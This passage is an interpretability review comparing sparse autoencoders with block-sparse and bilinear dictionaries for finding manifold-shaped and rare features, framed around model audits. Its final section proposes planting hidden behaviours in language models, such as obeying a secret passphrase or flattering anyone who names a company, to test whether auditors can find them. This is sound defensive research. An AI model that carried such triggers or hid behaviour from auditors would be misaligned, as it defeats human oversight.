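It is sometimes hard to tell whether an SAE lacks a latent for a feature because the feature is rare or because it lies on a manifold. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE trained on bird images that had no dedicated latent for purple underparts. The paper attributes this to how few of the birds had them. But purple is also a point on a continuous scale of colour, so latents for neighbouring colours might represent it together. The paper also found that larger untrained SAEs scored higher on matching latents to concepts because they had more latents to match. Studies of coverage therefore need an untrained SAE for comparison.

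### The error that remains

Another way to look for missing features is to study an SAE's error, the part of each activation it fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this error from the activation with a linear formula. If a dictionary lacks a direction altogether, the error contains the part of the activation along that direction, which a linear formula can recover. They predicted about half of the error this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs.

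In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the rest stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was fixed. Engels and colleagues infer that features not yet learned lie mostly in the part that shrinks. To test this, they trained a separate SAE on each part. The SAE for the constant part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A more careful method of choosing latent strengths barely reduced the constant part, so a weak encoder probably isn't the main cause of this error.

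Manifolds could cause some of this error. Zaher and colleagues argue that a small number of directions can't fully follow a curved surface. They could estimate a lasting error at only six layers, and among those it was higher in layers with more curvature. Engels and colleagues' experiments show that the constant part of the error differs from the rest, but they don't show that manifolds cause it.

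Average error is a poor measure of coverage for an auditor. Suppose a dangerous feature is active on one token in a million and makes up 10% of the activation's variance on that token. A dictionary that missed it completely would leave only an extra 0.00001% of the total variance unexplained. Larger SAEs also tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly as smaller ones do, so a low average error can hide contexts where errors persist as dictionaries grow.

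### Telling crowding from rarity

Researchers could separate the two causes with artificial activations. They would create two sets of features with identical frequencies, making the common features rays in one set and manifolds in the other. They would then train SAEs of different sizes on each set and count the rare features recovered. If manifolds cause SAEs to miss rare features, the difference between the two counts should grow with dictionary size. In a real model, researchers could count the latents on a known manifold, preferably one with many dimensions, in SAEs of increasing size.

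The two problems also have different remedies. Block-sparse featurizers, dictionaries whose entries are small subspaces, might stop one manifold from taking up thousands of entries, but they would still need examples of the rare feature. An auditor can address rarity by changing the dictionary's training data, which matters because Weng and colleagues remark that safety concepts tend to be infrequent. If an auditor collected text in which a feature was active on one token in 10,000 instead of one in a billion, Templeton and colleagues' rule suggests that a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents would probably include it. The auditor could do this for a suspected danger, such as instructions for making a weapon, but not for a passphrase that nobody on the audit team knows.

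## Whether manifolds can be found and catalogued without labels

An auditor who wants to list manifolds needs a method that finds ones nobody has named and gives much the same list each time. Bhalla and colleagues found one such manifold, for uncertainty in scientific measurements, by regrouping the latents of an ordinary SAE. Newer dictionaries do the grouping during training, so each entry is a small subspace. This training needs no labels, but researchers have mostly used labels afterwards to work out which entry holds which concept.

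### How a block dictionary works

In the block-sparse featurizers that Fel and colleagues developed at Goodfire, each entry is a block of *b* directions, which form the rows of a matrix **D**ᵢ. When block *i* is active, its code **z**ᵢ gives *b* coordinates that locate the activation within the block's subspace. The reconstruction is a sum over the active blocks:

**x** ≈ Σ **z**ᵢ**D**ᵢ

The encoder computes a code **z**ᵢ for every block, keeps the *k* blocks whose codes have the largest norms ‖**z**ᵢ‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates), and sets the rest to zero. Suppose *k* = 1 and two blocks have the codes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0). The encoder keeps both coordinates of the first block because its norm is 1 and the second block's is 0.9, even though the second has the largest single coordinate. Moving around a circle changes the coordinates but not the norm, so one block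 can stay active for the whole circle.

The coordinates can be negative, so two directions can cover a full circle, whereas an ordinary SAE needs at least three latents. The simplest version, which Fel and colleagues call "vanilla", learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version uses the same directions for both and keeps the directions within a block perpendicular. The group lasso version reduces each block's norm by a fixed amount and drops the blocks whose norm reaches zero.

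Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that blocks recovered known shapes in artificial data better than single SAE latents did. Blocks still did better when the SAE could use as many of its best directions as the block had.

### What blocks found in image models

Fel and colleagues trained block dictionaries on two image-recognition models, DINOv3 and the older InceptionV1, and on the image generator SDXL. On DINOv3 they compared blocks with single directions by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. Some of those bits identify which dictionary entries are active. Identifying 32 active blocks out of 8,192, each with three directions, takes about 298 bits. If the same directions are treated as 24,576 separate latents, identifying the 96 active ones takes about 902 bits.

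For reconstructions that explain 80% of the variance, the Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits when each block had two to four directions. The vanilla version's best block size ranged from one to three, which is weaker support for using blocks because a block of size one is just a direction.

Earlier researchers had found separate neurons and SAE latents in InceptionV1 for curves at different angles. A single 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every angle. As a curve made one full turn, the block's coordinates traced waves that repeated once, twice and three times, which carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second wave has the same value for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which explains why some of the neurons respond to both. Nobody had documented these waves before, but the team found them by showing the model curves at known angles.

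The researchers also found a block for lighting. They rendered twelve objects while moving a simulated sun, then ranked the blocks in DINOv3's dictionary by how closely each followed the lighting. The block for brightness tracked the true brightness at every height of the sun. The dictionary had learned this block without labels, but finding it required known lighting values, so an auditor could repeat the search only for a variable they already suspected.

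Fel and colleagues also suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied directly, so the evidence from language models is especially important for audits.

### Subspace-aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi selected blocks by norm in the same way in their subspace-aware SAE. They also penalized the singular values of each block's combined encoder and decoder. These values measure how strongly the block uses each of its dimensions, and the penalty pushes the weaker ones towards zero, so a block with six dimensions might in effect use only two. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a feature fills a sphere evenly, the best dictionary of this kind gives it a single block, but the proof only covers activations that contain no other feature.

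They trained a dictionary of 4,096 blocks on GPT-2, with six directions per block and 20 blocks active at once, and compared it with three kinds of SAE that had the same number of directions. One of their measures was absorption, a form of splitting in which a general latent stops responding to some inputs because a more specific one responds instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "snake" because the latent for "snake" already covers the first letter.

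| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of GPT-2's next-token predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for automated labels | 83.2% | 88.4% |

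The third row partly reflects block size, because the test scored each block as one unit but the SAE's latents individually. The fourth row is a fairer comparison. It measures how well a simple classifier can tell, for example, which weekday a text mentions, using either one block or up to six latents. Dalili and Mahdavi chose those blocks and latents by how well they detected weekdays, so this test also relied on labels.

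In Mistral 7B, blocks reduced the splitting of months but did not end it. The top 12 of the 77 SAE latents that responded to month names accounted for 28% of the activity, while the top two of eight such blocks accounted for 67%. The model also used what the blocks captured, since steering with one of them raised the probability that the next token would be a month from 5.6% to 78.7%.

### Quadratic latents and local regions

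Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, took a different approach and built latents from squared dot products. For a circle centred at the origin, such a latent might compute

*z* = (**v**₁ · **x**)² + (**v**₂ · **x**)²

where **v**₁ and **v**₂ are perpendicular directions in the circle's plane. The result is the squared radius at every point, so one latent responds equally to all seven days. Researchers can also work out the shape of its response from the weights alone, without running any text through the model.

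In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied a later version to the language model Qwen 3.5. They report that shapes with several dimensions are common in the model, and that latents combining several squares reconstruct activations better than latents with one. Their hand-picked examples include a latent for years and another for words related to the United States. However, squaring discards the sign, so if a model stored true and false statements at opposite ends of one direction, a latent with a single square would respond equally to both.

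*From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides a language model's activations into local regions, each with a few directions of variation. Fel and colleagues object that this method assigns each activation to one region, even though an activation might combine a day with a temperature. On artificial data, the method recovered about 38% of the variance in each shape's contribution, and 88% when they let the regions add together.

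### Whether the same blocks return

Researchers outside Goodfire have tested whether block dictionaries give the same entries each time. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) created artificial activations from 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present at a time. They gave the Grassmannian version favorable conditions: two blocks per feature and exactly four blocks active at once. The scores below are the average fraction of a feature's variance that each method recovered, first when the features occurred independently and then when some tended to occur together.

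| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same latents after the better of two regrouping methods | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping an ordinary SAE closed about 70% of the gap with blocks when the features were independent and 56% when they were correlated. An auditor who already has an SAE could gain a lot by regrouping it, without training a new dictionary.

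Across ten random starts, the dictionaries nearly always recovered lines, spheres, helices and doughnuts in a single block, but sometimes split other shapes between two. Each feature fit in a single block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't stop the splitting, and allowing eight active blocks made every feature split. The two blocks usually held perpendicular parts of the shape, so each covered variation that the other missed. An auditor would see two incomplete entries for one variable.

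Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature until one keeps it permanently. On the correlated features, this raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%. One manifold in ten was still poorly recovered, even though the test had only 128 features.

Their closest measurement on real models used DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that links images with text. They trained a block dictionary on each model and a third on both together, then matched blocks by when they were active. The joint dictionary contained matches for 82% of DINOv3's blocks but only 53% of CLIP's. Since the dictionaries differed in more than their random starts, these figures probably understate how stable the method is.

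No one seems to have published figures for language models on how many blocks reappear when training begins from a different random start or uses a wider dictionary. In the closest result, Dooms and colleagues found that bilinear autoencoders with different constraints recovered the same overall subspace but divided it into different entries. Two auditors could therefore agree on which part of activation space matters and still produce lists that don't match.

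### Choosing the block size

The researcher sets the block size before training. Blocks that are too small split features. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced their blocks from six directions to two, absorption in the ten concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%.

Blocks that are too large can merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-direction blocks that each held up to three unrelated lines. If a language model's dictionary merged poisons, cooking and gardening, an auditor might label the block "household topics" and miss the poisons. It isn't always obvious whether a block has merged several features. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 blocks responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within it. This could be one calendar feature or four features that the dictionary merged.

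One solution is to make every block large and measure how many dimensions it uses. Fel and colleagues did this with the stable rank, which is a block's total variance divided by the variance along the direction in which it varies most. In DINOv3 the average was about three, even for blocks with 16 dimensions, and they concluded that most of the model's concepts have two to four dimensions.

However, stable rank can understate how many dimensions a feature needs. In the InceptionV1 block, each of the three waves needs two dimensions. If each wave's variance divides evenly between its two dimensions, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the total variance, which gives a stable rank of about 3.4. A block with four dimensions would lose at least the third wave, which carries 12% of the variance.

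Training hasn't solved the problem either. In a test with known features, Dalili and Mahdavi's penalty reduced the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, but the correct value was 1. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a dictionary with blocks of one, two and three directions, hoping that each feature would be represented by a block of the right size. The larger blocks tended to have larger norms and captured the one-dimensional features. Correcting for size favoured the smallest blocks instead, and two other selection rules also failed.

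Block size also affects how many rare features a dictionary can include. The same 24,576 directions can form 24,576 latents or 4,096 blocks of six. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarest concepts in a dictionary had a frequency of roughly one divided by the number of live latents. If the same rule holds for blocks, which nobody seems to have tested, a concept would have to be about six times as common to get its own block.

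### Reading and labelling a block

An auditor can't interpret a block's coordinates one at a time, because many sets of coordinates describe the same block. If **Q** is any rotation, then

**zD** = (**zQ**ᵀ)(**QD**)

so a dictionary can rotate a block's directions and its code together without changing the reconstruction or the norm. One training run might give Monday the coordinates (1, 0), and another might give it (0.6, 0.8). The norm, which shows how strongly the concept is present, has the same meaning in both. So do the distances and angles between the points **zD** in activation space, which show that Tuesday is nearer to Monday than to Friday.

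Fel and colleagues choose axes by applying PCA to the points a block produces. But seven days spaced evenly around a circle vary equally in every direction, so PCA can't single out one pair of axes. PCA also ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on the model, so a direction with little variance could come last even if it has a large effect on behaviour. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide interpretable coordinates and that they often rely on inspecting blocks by hand.

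Because of rotation, auditors should compare two dictionaries by their subspaces and not by individual directions. If the directions within each block are perpendicular and have length one, a suitable measure of overlap is

‖**D**ₐ**D**ᵦᵀ‖² / *b*

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, however either block has rotated its directions. Two random blocks of three directions in DINOv3's 768-dimensional space would score about 0.004 on average.

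Blocks are somewhat harder to label than latents. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison, a language model described each block or latent from examples, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions scored three to five percentage points lower for blocks than for ordinary SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not cover all the related values in a block.

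The labelling test also measures only whether a label predicts that a block is active, so a label could score well without explaining what different positions mean. An auditor would need examples from several parts of the block to work that out. Sampling ten places in each of 4,096 blocks would give 40,960 sets of examples to read, compared with 24,576 if the same number of directions were separate latents. There seem to be no published measurements of how much work this would take in practice.

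Training with labels can make blocks more coherent. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used outlines of 75 kinds of object to guide a block dictionary for DINOv3. AI reviewers, who didn't know which method had produced each block, looked at pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block. They confirmed a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs, compared with 67.9% for a dictionary that had the same object labels but started from random directions and weighted its training goals less flexibly.

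Some of the benefit extended to objects without labels. When Chang and Krutsylo left out about half of the object categories during training, the best block for each omitted category detected it in 66.1% of the images that contained it, compared with 59.2% for the other dictionary. Known concepts might therefore help organise unknown ones, but Chang and Krutsylo still needed labels to find the best block for each omitted category.

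### Whether blocks have found a hidden danger

No published work seems to show a block dictionary finding a safety-relevant property that an SAE audit had missed. The closest application is in robotics, where *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) used a block to study how a robot recovers from failed attempts. The block helped trace that behaviour to less than 1.4% of the tokens in a training dataset, and masking those tokens during training removed the behaviour. An auditor could use the same method to find the source of a harmful behaviour, although the result doesn't show that an SAE would have missed it.

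The paper also compared blocks with SAEs trained on the same 52 million activations from MolmoAct2, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. It tested how many entries it took to redirect the robot's reach from one object to another, and how fully those entries reproduced the effect of replacing the full activations.

| Activations changed | Blocks used | Effect reproduced | SAE latents used | Effect reproduced |
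|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Output position | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer entries in the first two cases, but each block contained three directions. On the camera image, about 20 blocks used 61 directions and did worse than 36 latents. The robot results therefore give an auditor little reason to expect blocks to expose behaviour that latents can't.

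### A test with planted features

Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial data had known shapes but no difference in rarity, and no other features competed for the dictionary's entries. A better test for audits would plant features in a real language model. Researchers could train copies of one model, each with a hidden behaviour that depends on a variable they chose:

| Type of variable | Common in the dictionary's training data | Rare in the dictionary's training data |
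|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Financial advice becomes riskier as the user's stated wealth rises | The same change, but only for users in one obscure profession |
| On or off | The model flatters anyone who mentions a particular company | The model obeys anyone who types a secret passphrase |

Researchers can train a behaviour into a model, but they can't choose the shape of the feature behind it. Before testing any dictionary, they would have to use labelled prompts and steering to check that the model stores wealth along a curve. They would also need to control how often each feature appears. With 300 million training tokens, as in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiment, a feature active on one token in ten million would appear about 30 times, which would give every dictionary some chance to learn it.

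They would train ordinary SAEs and block dictionaries on the same activations with the same number of directions, and repeat this for several widths and random starts. They should also regroup the SAEs' latents, because regrouping did fairly well on artificial data. The first score would use the answer key to measure how well one block, or an equal number of directions from an SAE, predicts the planted variable on new prompts, and how often that result recurs across random starts.

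For the second score, auditors who didn't know what had been planted would search each catalogue for a fixed time. Some copies should contain no planted behaviour, to measure false alarms, and some auditors should have only ordinary chat access, for comparison. Each method would need about 93 independent audits to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 50%.

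If blocks did better on the common continuous features but every dictionary missed the rare ones, using geometry would make the list easier to read but not complete. If a dictionary had a good entry according to the answer key, but auditors couldn't find it, the obstacle would be labelling. If regrouped SAEs did as well as the blocks, a new kind of dictionary would be unnecessary. And if blocks missed passphrases that ordinary latents caught, because the same directions make fewer entries when grouped into blocks, an auditor would have to choose between a better-organised list and one that covers more rare features.
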